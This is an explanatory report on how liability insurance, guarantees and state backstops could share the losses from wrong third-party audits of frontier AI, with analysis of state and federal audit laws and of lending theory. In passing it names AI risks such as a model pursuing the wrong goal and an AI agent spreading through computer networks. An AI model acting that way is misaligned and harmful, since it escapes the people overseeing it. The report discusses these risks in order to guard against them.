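# Insurance and government backstops for third-party audits of frontier AI systems

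## How frontier AI is audited and who pays for it

In a frontier AI audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a leading AI developer's safety and security claims and practices. American lawmakers began writing these audits into law in 2026, and most of the resulting laws and bills let the developer choose and pay the auditor. If an auditor mistakenly clears a system that later does serious damage, the people harmed may go uncompensated because neither the auditor nor the developer has the money, or because no law makes either of them pay.

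Proposals for spreading the cost of a wrong audit opinion use liability insurance, guarantees and government backstops. A guarantee is a third party's promise to pay a stated part of a loss that someone else would otherwise bear. A government backstop is a commitment to cover losses beyond what private parties can or must pay. Whether such a scheme makes auditors and developers more or less careful depends on how it divides the loss, what work auditors do and whom they do it for.

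### What an auditor examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "frontier AI audit" and contains the most detailed plan for one. It defines "frontier" AI as general-purpose AI whose performance is at most a year behind the best. Auditors verify particular claims, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run. They also evaluate the developer's systems and practices against a standard, which may be a regulation, industry best practice or the developer's own safety policy. The risks in scope include deliberate misuse (such as a customer using a model for a cyberattack), unintended behavior (such as a model pursuing the wrong goal), theft of the model or of user data, and social effects such as addiction.

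A model can cause harm even if its developer never sells it, because thieves can steal it or staff can use it inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organization, including its computing hardware and how its managers make safety decisions. To do this, auditors need to interview staff and have access to model internals, training processes, and records of governance and how the company allocates its computing power. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

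Developers already test their own models and know more about them than any outsider does, but they also want to release them. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. Outside testers don't face that pressure, but they usually lack the access that developers have. Audits are meant to combine independence with inside knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. However, neither body depends on fees from the companies it tests, so their record is weak evidence of how a private auditor would behave when its next contract depends on the client.

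The value of an audit opinion depends on how much the auditor took on trust, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art, the auditor sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 remove more of the remaining assumptions, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. They say neither of these two levels is yet feasible, for technical and organizational reasons. A developer could therefore mislead its auditor and still receive a clean AAL-1 report,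 and anyone who insures such reports will have to decide whether the developer or the auditor should pay when that happens.

An audit opinion can also become wrong without anyone having made a mistake, because developers often change their models and the software around them. A conclusion that was accurate when signed may mislead within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state its assumptions and expire automatically when they no longer hold. A scheme that pays out on wrong opinions needs such a rule, or claims will turn into disputes over whether the opinion was wrong when the auditor signed it or became wrong later.

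### Who does the work, and on whose money

The field is young and includes both the two government institutes and private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous capabilities and behavior. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, another AI research organization, and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. They bring a good deal of practical knowledge to the plan, but some of the people calling for auditing to grow rapidly are employed by organizations that would do the auditing.

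Most third-party assessments still use only public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers that grant deeper access typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow fast, and they expect that an audit will sometimes need a wider range of skills than one organization has, so several would have to form a consortium or subcontract.

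The audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement called the auditee-pays model. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on their clients. They also ask philanthropists, investors, insurers and AI companies to fund independent checks on the quality of audits, and philanthropists, governments and frontier developers to fund the research that AAL-3 and AAL-4 require.

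Audits cost more as the level of assurance rises. Where no law sets that level, a developer that buys its own audit also decides how thorough it is. A developer that chooses a thorough audit bears a cost that a less careful rival can avoid, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want wide participation.

### What the law requires or rewards

Illinois was the first state to require audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and the audit duty begins on January 1, 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each year, these developers must hire an independent third party to judge whether they have substantially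 complied with the Act and to assess their internal controls. They must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

This question is narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues have in mind. Much of the Illinois auditor's job is to check whether the developer follows a safety framework it wrote itself, so a company with a weak framework could pass honestly.

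The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the version before the final enrolled bill) lets the developer pay the auditor but forbids it to make the fee depend on the result. It also forbids the developer to retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. This rules out auditors who own shares in their clients. It might also rule out an insurer that covers the developer's losses, since that arguably gives the insurer a financial interest in the developer. A court or regulator would have to settle the point before anyone built a scheme that used such insurers as auditors. The lead auditor must sign the report. The civil penalties that Levi and colleagues describe fall on the developer and are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just meets the revenue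 threshold, these maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue.

California took a voluntary route with its main bill, SB 813. The Senate concurred in the Assembly's amendments on August 30 by 37 votes to none, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It concerns independent verification organizations (IVOs), which in the general proposal are private bodies that a government licenses to certify AI developers against set safety outcomes. Weeks earlier, on July 29, the law professor Weil (2026) wrote in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the bill had failed that session, and that it would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met an accredited body's standards.

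The liability shield was dropped. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited to a standard under the new chapter is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." Developers do not have to hire an IVO. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. Designation recognizes an IVO's expertise and is not a state endorsement of any model. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates and on terms that do not depend on the outcome.

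The statute's minimum criteria cover technical staff, methods for assessing risk, conflicts of interest and independence from the client. They include no minimum capital requirement and no duty to carry insurance, though the agency could add one. The audit provision in the engrossed Illinois text has no such minimum either.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. Under the version Newsom signed, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits the law covers. They may not seek a job with a client while auditing it, and they must turn down work where a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor who breaks the rules risks removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General.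 Auditors fund the registry through annual fees.

Connecticut lawmakers chose to pilot IVOs. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organizations for the pilot, according to an analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), and will administer it, according to Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs. The legislature's analysis places the pilot in SB 5, while Fathom places it in HB 5222. The pilot begins on July 1, 2027, according to the audit firm BABL AI, and lasts four years, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*. Weil writes that certification would help a company in court without shielding it entirely. Because the reward for an audit is legal protection, a lenient certificate could weaken injured people's claims.

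The most demanding scheme is still a proposal. Members of both parties introduced the federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the House on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two committees the same day. It has two tiers, both measured over the preceding 36 months:

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | over $50 million | at least $1 billion | Annual audit of compliance with its own published framework |
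| Very large developer | over $5 billion | at least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The IVO would have a harder job than the compliance auditor, because it would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that an IVO must refer any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and that a developer in breach could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers. It names the Illinois law as one it would override, so the Illinois audits might never begin if Congress passed the bill soon enough.

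The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the government to revoke an IVO's license if models it had verified fell short of acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO could keep its license by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to make the fix was to blame. This rule gives auditors a stake in being right. It also gives them a reason to write down every weakness they can think of, since a long list of warnings would be their best defense later.

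### Why a paid auditor may take too little care

Economists have names for several ways in which these arrangements can go wrong, and four of them matter for audits.

An agency cost is the loss that arises when one party acts for another, has different interests and works partly out of the other's sight. The public relies on an auditor to be strict, but it sees only a redacted report and cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. The developer sees much more and generally wants to pass. Weil argues that competition makes this worse, because an IVO that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that can choose among IVOs will find the most lenient one. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Licensing is the standard remedy, and Weil grants that the fear of losing a license or a reputation helps somewhat. But he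 objects that a regulator would need much the same expertise to check the IVOs' judgments, and governments outsourced the work because they lacked that expertise. This seems right, but his case rests on analogy. The Connecticut pilot has not started and California has yet to publish its criteria, so neither program has a record that shows how lenient licensed IVOs will be.

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. The liability shield in the earlier SB 813 would have been a clear case, because it would have let a certified developer leave victims with some of the cost of later harm. Weil argues that the developer would then have had a reason to do whatever earned the shield and little reason to reduce risk in any other way.

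Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest parties to be the most eager to buy insurance when its price does not reflect their risk. If an insurer charges every frontier developer the same premium for liability cover because it cannot tell which ones guard their models well, the developer with the worst security gets the best bargain and is the first to sign, while careful developers may decide the price is too high and stay away. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem in the market for AI itself, where cautious developers pay for real precautions and less cautious ones make similar claims while spending less. Good audits would help in both markets by letting the buyer or insurer see the difference, but superficial audits would issue certificates without revealing it.

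A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause, so liability for the excess does not deter it. Illinois law counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. An auditor with $20 million in assets (an invented figure) could pay only 2% of a $1 billion loss. It would go bankrupt either way, so it has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion. Developers are far richer, but Weil argues that the largest harms their systems might cause greatly exceed the companies' liquidation value.

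This weakens an auditor's incentive to test thoroughly. Suppose extra testing would lower the probability of a harm of size *L* by an amount *d*. The testing is worth *d × L* to the public. If the auditor has assets *A*, and a court would make it pay for a mistake with probability *q*, the testing is worth only *d × q ×* the smaller of *L* and *A* to the auditor. Suppose the same hypothetical auditor could spend $200,000 on a month of testing that lowers the probability of a $1 billion harm by one in a thousand. That month is worth $1 million to the public, five times its cost, but at most $20,000 to the auditor, even if every victim sued and won (*q* = 1). Fear of losing its license or reputation would give the auditor more reason to test, but that fear would have to be worth another $180,000 before the auditor did the extra work unprompted.

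The developer could pay for the extra month. It has more to lose than the auditor, but it also loses money if the release is delayed, and, like the auditor, it has no financial reason to count harm beyond what its own assets could cover. So the public relies on an opinion that the developer often pays for, and neither the developer nor the auditor bears the full loss if the opinion is wrong.

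## Three losses a scheme can cover and the ways to share them

Anyone who wants to insure or guarantee frontier AI audits must first decide which of three losses to cover. A developer may owe damages for harm that its system causes. An auditor may owe damages for the opinion that cleared the system, or may lose what it spent on staff, secure facilities and tools if too few developers hire it. Proposals often treat these losses as one, but covering each one helps different people and changes different decisions.

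No government appears to run a guarantee for AI auditors. The signed text of California's law on IVOs, as reproduced by GovBuddy, offers auditors no guarantee or indemnity. The nearest proposals address harm from AI systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the government stand behind private insurers after an AI catastrophe. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) argues for a mutual insurer owned jointly by frontier developers. Trout, Kvist and Dattani all work for a company that sells AI insurance. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the think tank CSIS that Fathom paid for, also recommends a federal backstop.

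### Who gains from each kind of cover

Suppose an auditor clears a model that then helps criminals do $100 million of damage. A court orders the developer to pay the victims in full. The developer then sues the auditor, arguing that a competent audit would have found the weakness, and wins $30 million. The damage is still $100 million, because the auditor's payment only shifts part of the developer's loss to the auditor. But a scheme that reimbursed both companies in full would pay out $130 million unless its contracts deducted the $30 million overlap.

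Cover for the developer's liability mostly protects its shareholders, unless the damage exceeds what the developer could pay, in which case victims gain. It encourages the developer to build and guard its systems carefully if the insurer charges careless developers more, and discourages such care if everyone pays the same. For now, developers carry most of this loss themselves. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the same reporter that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody sells it. OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million, according to CSIS, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

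An auditor's liability for a wrong opinion falls under errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. This insurance protects the auditor and makes compensation more likely for anyone who successfully sues the auditor, but it also weakens the auditor's own reason to be careful unless the insurer checks the auditor's work or raises the premium after bad audits. Suppose an auditor with $20 million in assets buys a policy that pays up to $100 million after the auditor has paid the first $5 million. Claimants can now collect up to $105 million from the policy and the deductible, instead of at most $20 million, but the most the auditor can lose on a claim within the policy's limit falls from $20 million to $5 million.

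The auditor can lose its investment even if it never signs a wrong opinion. For example, it might borrow $10 million to build a secure facility and hire specialists before the Illinois audit duty begins in 2028, and Congress might then pass a law that overrides Illinois. If the auditor could recover only $2 million by selling the equipment, it and its lender would together lose $8 million. Cover for this loss would directly help the auditor's owners and lenders and might persuade more firms to enter the field, but it would not give any of them a direct reason to audit well.

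Cover against a fall in demand might affect how strict auditors are. An auditor with a large loan and one big client can hardly afford to lose that client, so the cover could make it easier to report bad findings. But it would also reduce the auditor's losses if clients left because its work was poor. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the cover pays for every fall in demand or only for those the auditor could not have prevented.

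### Ways to share a loss, and two alternatives

With insurance, the policyholder pays a premium in advance and the insurer promises to cover specified losses up to a limit. The policyholder usually pays the first part of a loss, called the deductible, so it still has some reason to avoid the loss. Trout and colleagues define liability insurance as cover for what the policyholder legally owes to others, typically including its defense costs. Insurers can pass on part of their own risk by buying insurance themselves, called reinsurance.

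A guarantor usually protects someone who has taken on another party's risk, such as a lender or an insurer. *Guarantees*, a study by Camelo Vega and Toledano based on interviews with more than 30 climate finance practitioners, describes two kinds of guarantee that would cover the auditor's $10 million loan differently. A partial credit guarantee covers part of the borrower's debt payments whatever caused the default, so it would pay even if the auditor had lost its clients through poor work. A partial risk guarantee covers the whole default, but only if a named government-related risk caused it. If the named risk were a repeal of audit laws, the guarantee would pay if the auditor defaulted because Congress overrode Illinois's audit law, but not if it defaulted because it lost clients to a better competitor. The auditor and its lender would keep that commercial risk, which they are better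 able to judge.

A government backstop can be a guarantee to insurers, reinsurance, or a promise to pay victims directly. Each is a backstop because the government pays last.

An indemnity is one party's promise to compensate another for a loss, often as a clause in a contract they already have. A developer might promise to repay its auditor for the costs of any lawsuit that resulted from false information the developer supplied. This requires no insurer, but the auditor can recover only as much as the developer is able to pay.

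In a surety bond, a surety, usually an insurance company, promises a beneficiary that someone else will perform a stated duty. If a state required each auditor to post a $500,000 bond and an auditor failed to finish an audit, the surety would pay up to $500,000 to have the work completed and would then try to recover the money from the auditor. An insurer normally cannot recover the money it pays on a valid claim from its own policyholder. Under a bond, the auditor bears the final loss as long as it can pay, so the surety has a reason to check the auditor's finances and record before issuing the bond.

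A state pays a grant before anyone knows whether there will be a loss, so if it gives an auditor $5 million for a secure facility, it spends that money whether the auditor succeeds or fails. If it instead guarantees $5 million of a loan, with a 20% chance of having to pay the full amount, its expected cost is $1 million. The guarantee is cheaper on average, but it only helps the auditor build the facility if a lender is willing to make the loan.

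A legal safe harbor removes liability instead of sharing the loss. The early draft of California's SB 813 offered an affirmative defense against certain civil claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An affirmative defense lets a defendant win even if everything the claimant alleges is true. Someone who lost $1 million to a certified system could have recovered nothing, whereas a liability insurer would have paid the $1 million on the developer's behalf.

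Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in government and industry share Weil's worry that a shield would weaken developers' reasons to manage risk. Cheap insurance without conditions raises much the same objection, although it at least pays the victims. Trout and colleagues favor clearer liability rules but warn against blanket immunity in return for certification, which they see as a crude replacement for liability insurance. Several of them work for insurers, which would lose business if such immunity became common. The warning is still sound, because a developer with immunity has little need of an insurer, so no insurer would be checking its precautions.

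Even without a safe harbor, victims may have nobody to sue. Courts often hold a company liable only for harm it could have foreseen, and AI systems can fail in ways that nobody foresaw. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes "AI guarantee schemes" that would pay victims in these cases, funded at least partly by the AI industry. The paper leans toward compulsory membership to avoid adverse selection. Despite the name, the proposed scheme is closer to a compensation fund than to a loan guarantee. It would cover harm for which no one is liable, which an auditor's insurance policy would never do.

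### Splitting a loss between an insurer and the state

When an insurer covers a developer or an auditor, the state can take over part of the insurer's loss in several ways. A proportional guarantee covers a fixed fraction of every loss. A first-loss guarantee covers each loss from the first dollar up to a ceiling, and an excess-layer guarantee covers only the part above a threshold.

*L* is the loss, in millions of dollars, that remains after the policyholder has paid its deductible. A 50% proportional guarantee costs the state 0.5 × *L*. A guarantee of the first $20 million costs it the smaller of *L* and 20. A guarantee of everything above $60 million costs it *L* − 60 if *L* is more than 60, and nothing otherwise. The insurer pays the rest. The table shows the results for losses of $20 million and $100 million.

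| What the state covers | State pays on $20m | State pays on $100m | Insurer saves by preventing a $20m loss | Insurer saves by preventing a $100m loss | Insurer saves by limiting a $100m loss to $60m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of every loss | $10m | $50m | $10m | $50m | $20m |
| The first $20m | $20m | $20m | $0 | $80m | $40m |
| Everything above $60m | $0 | $40m | $20m | $60m | $0 |

Under the proportional guarantee, the insurer has half the usual incentive to prevent a loss of any size. It would pay $8 million for a precaution that is certain to prevent a $20 million loss, but it would not pay $12 million, even though the precaution would still be worth that price to society.

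The first-loss guarantee leaves the insurer with no financial reason to prevent a loss of $20 million or less. The insurer still pays every dollar above $20 million, so it has a strong reason to prevent very large losses and to stop small ones from growing. It might ignore frequent minor failures, such as small leaks of user data, and concentrate on disasters. That would be a mistake if the minor failures are early signs of the disasters.

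Under the guarantee above $60 million, by contrast, the insurer has full reason to prevent small losses and good reason to prevent large ones, because it pays $60 million whenever a large one happens. But once a loss has passed $60 million, the insurer saves nothing by containing it. If an AI agent is still spreading through computer networks at that point, only the state has money at stake in shutting it down quickly. A state that chooses this design should either write emergency duties into the contract or leave the insurer a small share of losses above $60 million. Lenders retain a share of the risk in loan guarantees for the same reason.

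The average cost to the state depends on how often losses of each size occur. Suppose, for illustration, that a $20 million loss has a 5% annual chance and a $100 million loss has a 0.5% annual chance. The state's expected yearly cost is then $750,000 for the proportional guarantee, $1.1 million for the first-loss guarantee and $200,000 for the excess layer. If the chance of the larger loss is instead 2%, the first-loss guarantee costs $1.4 million, about a quarter more, while the cost of the excess layer quadruples to $800,000. The excess layer has the lowest expected cost in this example, but that cost depends most heavily on the probability of a rare catastrophe, which nobody can estimate well for frontier AI.

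Trout and colleagues, like CSIS, prefer that government money pay for losses from AI catastrophes beyond what private money covers, as in the American scheme for nuclear accidents. Private companies would bear the ordinary losses, and the state would take on those that insurers can't. This seems the better choice for harm from AI systems, provided someone has a duty to contain a loss once it is large enough for the state to pay.

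The contract must also define what counts as a single loss. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, so a defect in one model could cause losses for many policyholders at once. Suppose such a defect costs five customers of the same insurer $20 million each. If the contract treats these as five losses, the guarantee above $60 million pays nothing and the first-loss guarantee pays $100 million. If it treats them as one loss of $100 million, the guarantee above $60 million pays $40 million and the first-loss guarantee pays $20 million. The proportional guarantee pays $50 million either way.

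The guarantee changes how much the insurer can lose, but none of these splits gives the developer or the auditor a larger stake. The insurer must pass that change on to them through premiums, deductibles and conditions. If it cannot tell careful clients from careless ones, even a well-designed split between the insurer and the state will do little to make AI systems safer.

### Three audits and who should pay

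The trigger is the contract term that specifies which event makes the insurer or guarantor pay. Three hypothetical audits, each ending in a clean opinion, show why the trigger matters.

In one of the three losses, the auditor follows the agreed standard and tests thoroughly, but the model later causes serious harm in a way that nobody had thought to test for. The developer and its insurer should pay, because the developer chose to release the system and earned money from it. Any backstop should cover damage beyond their means. The auditor should generally pay nothing, even though making auditors pay regardless of fault might push them to invent better tests and spare courts from judging an audit with hindsight. A single unlucky case would bankrupt most auditors, and the others would probably raise their fees or turn away the developers that most need an audit. The auditor's policy will pay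 here if it covers any case where "harm follows a clean opinion," but not if it requires that the audit "fell below the agreed standard."

Harm can also occur years after the audit. Errors-and-omissions policies typically cover claims made while the policy is in force, as the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). An auditor that signs an opinion in 2028, drops its policy in 2029 and is sued in 2030 has no cover unless it bought an extension for late claims. Halbreich adds that after a merger, a claim about conduct both before and after the deal may be covered by neither the old policy nor the new one. Auditors in a young field will often merge or close, and a claim over an audit that continues from year to year could easily go uncovered this way. An occurrence policy, which covers accidents that happen during the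 policy period no matter when the claim is made, would avoid some of these problems, but it would still have to specify whether the "occurrence" is the faulty audit or the later harm.

Suppose the auditor skips half the tests and the model happens to cause no harm. A policy that pays only after harm would pay nothing, and the auditor would keep its fee. If serious harm follows one careless audit in 50, that policy would not cover the other 49. The auditor should pay to have the work redone, and the state should pay nothing. A surety bond suits this case well if it pays out after a failed back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the audit and finds the original work inadequate.

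California's law requires the state to consider poor documentation and failures to follow appropriate standards, whether or not anyone was hurt, when it writes its procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. But the law does not create liability solely for failing to meet a standard under it. A careless IVO could therefore lose its designation without owing anyone money under this law.

In the last case, the developer hides test results that would have changed the auditor's opinion, and harm follows. The developer should bear the whole cost, including the auditor's legal bills. A policy that pays whenever "the opinion was wrong" would put the cost on the auditor's insurer instead. Ruling out payment after any deception would leave victims uncompensated if the developer couldn't pay. It would be better for the scheme to pay them first and then recover the money from the developer, much as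 a surety does. The auditor should contribute only if a careful auditor working at the same assurance level would have noticed the deception. That will often be hard to show at AAL-1, where the auditor takes much of the developer's information on trust.

Ohio's House Bill 628, which CSIS says was still in committee in early August 2026, would have courts presume that a verified developer was not liable for harm within the risk category that an IVO had checked. A claimant could overcome this presumption with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a material misrepresentation to the IVO, or concealment of material risks that came to light after verification. CSIS calls the bill the reference text for a mature IVO law, but injured people would have to meet this high standard with the least access to the evidence, which is likely to be in the developer's own files.

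Insurers can also deny cover because of what a client told them. Halbreich warns that answers about governance in an insurance application can become warranties, promises the insurer may later use to reject a claim. A clause that canceled cover for any inaccurate answer would treat an honest mistake like a lie. It could also discourage companies from writing problems down. Trout and colleagues point to cyber insurance, where companies have suppressed investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

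Any trigger that depends on fault needs good records. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits can help assign liability accurately after an incident because they leave documentation. Trout and colleagues want insurers to require logs of what an AI system received and did, since an insurer may otherwise have little evidence beyond the policyholder's own account. An auditor's working papers and a developer's logs would help show which of the three cases had occurred. The scheme should require auditors and developers to keep these records as a condition of coverage.

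The developer's insurer, the auditor's insurer and the state should also agree on their wording. Camelo Vega and Toledano found that many types of guarantee have no standard definition of what they cover and no consistent trigger, so the promises of several guarantors in one deal may overlap or leave gaps. CSIS gives the example of an exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A claimant's lawyer could strip a company of its cover just by mentioning AI in a complaint.

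Disputes over wording can also delay payment for years. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack because the policies excluded acts of war. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. CSIS therefore wants any federal AI backstop to specify in advance which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be and which official decides whether the conditions are met.

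## Why a lender must keep part of the loss

The best-developed theory of how to split a loss comes from bank lending. A lender, like an auditor, must judge a company that knows more about itself than outsiders do. Governments have also long covered lenders' losses. The first public scheme dates from 1915, and by the early 2000s more than 2,250 guarantee schemes of various types operated in over 70 countries (Gozzi and Schmukler, 2015, *Public Credit Guarantees and Access to Finance*).

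Covering a lender's losses makes the lender more willing to lend but gives it less reason to check the borrower. How much of the loss the lender must keep depends on what its checks cost and how effective they are.

### Why lenders turn good borrowers away

When people want to borrow more than banks have to lend, banks often turn some applicants away instead of raising interest rates, even if those applicants offer to pay a higher rate. Economists call this credit rationing, and *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) explains how it can last. In the paper's model, the interest rate affects who applies for a loan and what borrowers do with the money, so a higher rate can leave the bank worse off.

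Both effects arise because a borrower's losses are limited, so it gains from risk in a way that its lender doesn't. If a project does very well, the borrower repays the fixed amount it owes and keeps the rest. If the project fails, the borrower loses its own stake and any collateral (property it pledged to the lender), and the lender bears the remaining loss.

Suppose two firms each want to borrow $1 million without collateral. One has a project that is certain to return $1.2 million. The other's project has an 80% chance of returning $1.5 million and otherwise returns nothing, so its average return is also $1.2 million. The lender cannot tell the firms apart. At 20% interest both are willing to borrow, though the safe firm only breaks even, and the lender expects to get back an average of $1.08 million per loan. Raising the rate to 25% causes adverse selection, because the safe firm drops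 out and only the risky one still borrows. The lender then expects to get back $1 million, so it earns no interest on average. It would have to charge the risky firm 35% to do as well as it did at 20%.

The interest rate can also change how a single borrower behaves. Suppose a firm can use a $1 million loan for a safe project with a 90% chance of returning $1.4 million, or for a risky one with a 60% chance of returning $1.5 million. Either returns nothing if it fails. The safe project returns $1.26 million on average, while the risky one returns $900,000, less than it costs. At 20% interest the firm expects to keep $180,000 from either project, and at any lower rate it prefers the safe one. At 25% it expects to keep $135,000 from the safe project and $150,000 from the risky one, so it picks the risky one. The lender's expected repayment then falls from $1.08 million to $750,000. Raising the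 rate further can't recover the loss, because the lender would get back only $900,000 on average even if it took everything the risky project earned. The lender does best to charge 20% and turn away any applicants it can't fund at that rate.

The lender could ask for more collateral instead. In Stiglitz and Weiss's model, this raises the lender's return from any given borrower but can worsen the mix of borrowers. Borrowers who can pledge more are usually wealthier, and wealthier people tend to be less worried about risk, so they may choose riskier projects.

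Credit rationing is not inevitable. Other economists showed that it disappears from the 1981 model if firms can raise money by selling shares, as Stiglitz (1995) acknowledged in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing in Markets with Adverse Selection*. Shareholders, unlike lenders, would gain from an unusually good result.

A guarantee makes a lender more willing to accept applicants it would otherwise turn away, but it does not make them any safer. It can also remove the lender's reason to keep its rate down. Suppose the government promises, for no fee, to repay 80% of the $1 million loan if the firm choosing between the two projects defaults. At 20% interest, the firm picks the safe project and the lender expects to receive $1.16 million, including the government's payments. At 49%, the firm picks the risky project and the lender expects about $1.21 million, compared with only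 $894,000 without the guarantee. The lender will therefore charge 49% unless competition or the scheme's rules prevent it. The government's expected cost then rises from $80,000 to $320,000, and the loan funds a project that returns less on average than it costs.

### Why outside investors want the monitor to have a stake

Stiglitz and Weiss assumed that the lender cannot observe what the borrower does. *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1997) added a monitor that can restrain the borrower, at a cost. The monitor might be a bank that lends its depositors' money or a venture capitalist whose investment encourages others to invest.

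In their model, a firm needs money for a project that returns *R* if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the firm's managers work diligently, the chance of success is *p*<sub>H</sub>. If they don't, it falls to *p*<sub>L</sub>, but they enjoy a private benefit worth *B*, such as an easier life or a pet project. The managers will be diligent only if success pays them at least *B*/Δ*p*, where Δ*p* is *p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub>. When *B* is large, that leaves too little for outside investors, who refuse to lend unless the firm can put in a lot of its own money.

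A monitor can spend *c* to stop the worst of this behavior, which cuts the managers' private benefit from *B* to a smaller amount, *b*. They then need only *b*/Δ*p* to stay diligent, and investors can receive more. However, investors cannot see whether the monitor did its work. If the monitor receives *R*<sub>m</sub> when the project succeeds, it expects to keep *p*<sub>H</sub> × *R*<sub>m</sub> − *c* if it monitors and *p*<sub>L</sub> × *R*<sub>m</sub> if it does not. It will monitor only if

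*R*<sub>m</sub> ≥ *c*/Δ*p*.

Suppose monitoring costs $15,000 and raises a project's chance of success by 5 percentage points. The monitor must then stand to gain at least $300,000 from success, 20 times the cost of monitoring, for the work to be worthwhile. The multiple is so large because monitoring changes the outcome in only one project out of 20.

A payment this large would leave the monitor with a substantial profit, so competition forces monitors to put some of their own money into the project at the start. Holmstrom and Tirole stress that the monitor's incentive to work comes from the difference between what it receives after success and after failure, not from this investment, which is the price it pays for that position. But monitors with no capital cannot pay that price, so in their model monitors' total capital limits how many firms can borrow. When that capital shrinks, the firms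 with the least money of their own lose their funding first.

In Holmstrom and Tirole's model, investors can deposit money with a bank that monitors the firm, or invest in the firm directly after a monitor has bought a large enough stake, and the result is the same. Holmstrom and Tirole call the second arrangement certification and use it to show why a rule about the monitor's capital is not enough. Regulators often require a bank's own capital to be at least a certain fraction of the money it invests. A certifier that invests only its own money has a ratio of 100%, but it may have little to lose if the firms it certifies fail. To trust the certifier, investors need to know how much it loses when a firm it approved fails.

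More thorough monitoring also requires a larger stake. Holmstrom and Tirole point out that commercial banks usually monitor lightly and fund most of their lending with other people's money, while venture capitalists are closely involved in running firms and own a much larger share of each.

Holmstrom and Tirole called their models too primitive for firm conclusions about policy. One unrealistic assumption is that all of a monitor's projects succeed or fail together. But if the projects had no tendency to fail together, a monitor with enough of them would need no capital of its own. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 similar loans, and monitoring cuts the default rate from 8% to 3%. If defaults are independent, a careful lender will have about 30 and a careless one about 80, so investors can tell them apart and refuse to pay the careless one. If a recession can push up defaults on all the loans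 at once, 80 defaults might just be bad luck. Investors then can't tell from the lender's record how well it monitored, so the lender has to bear part of the losses.

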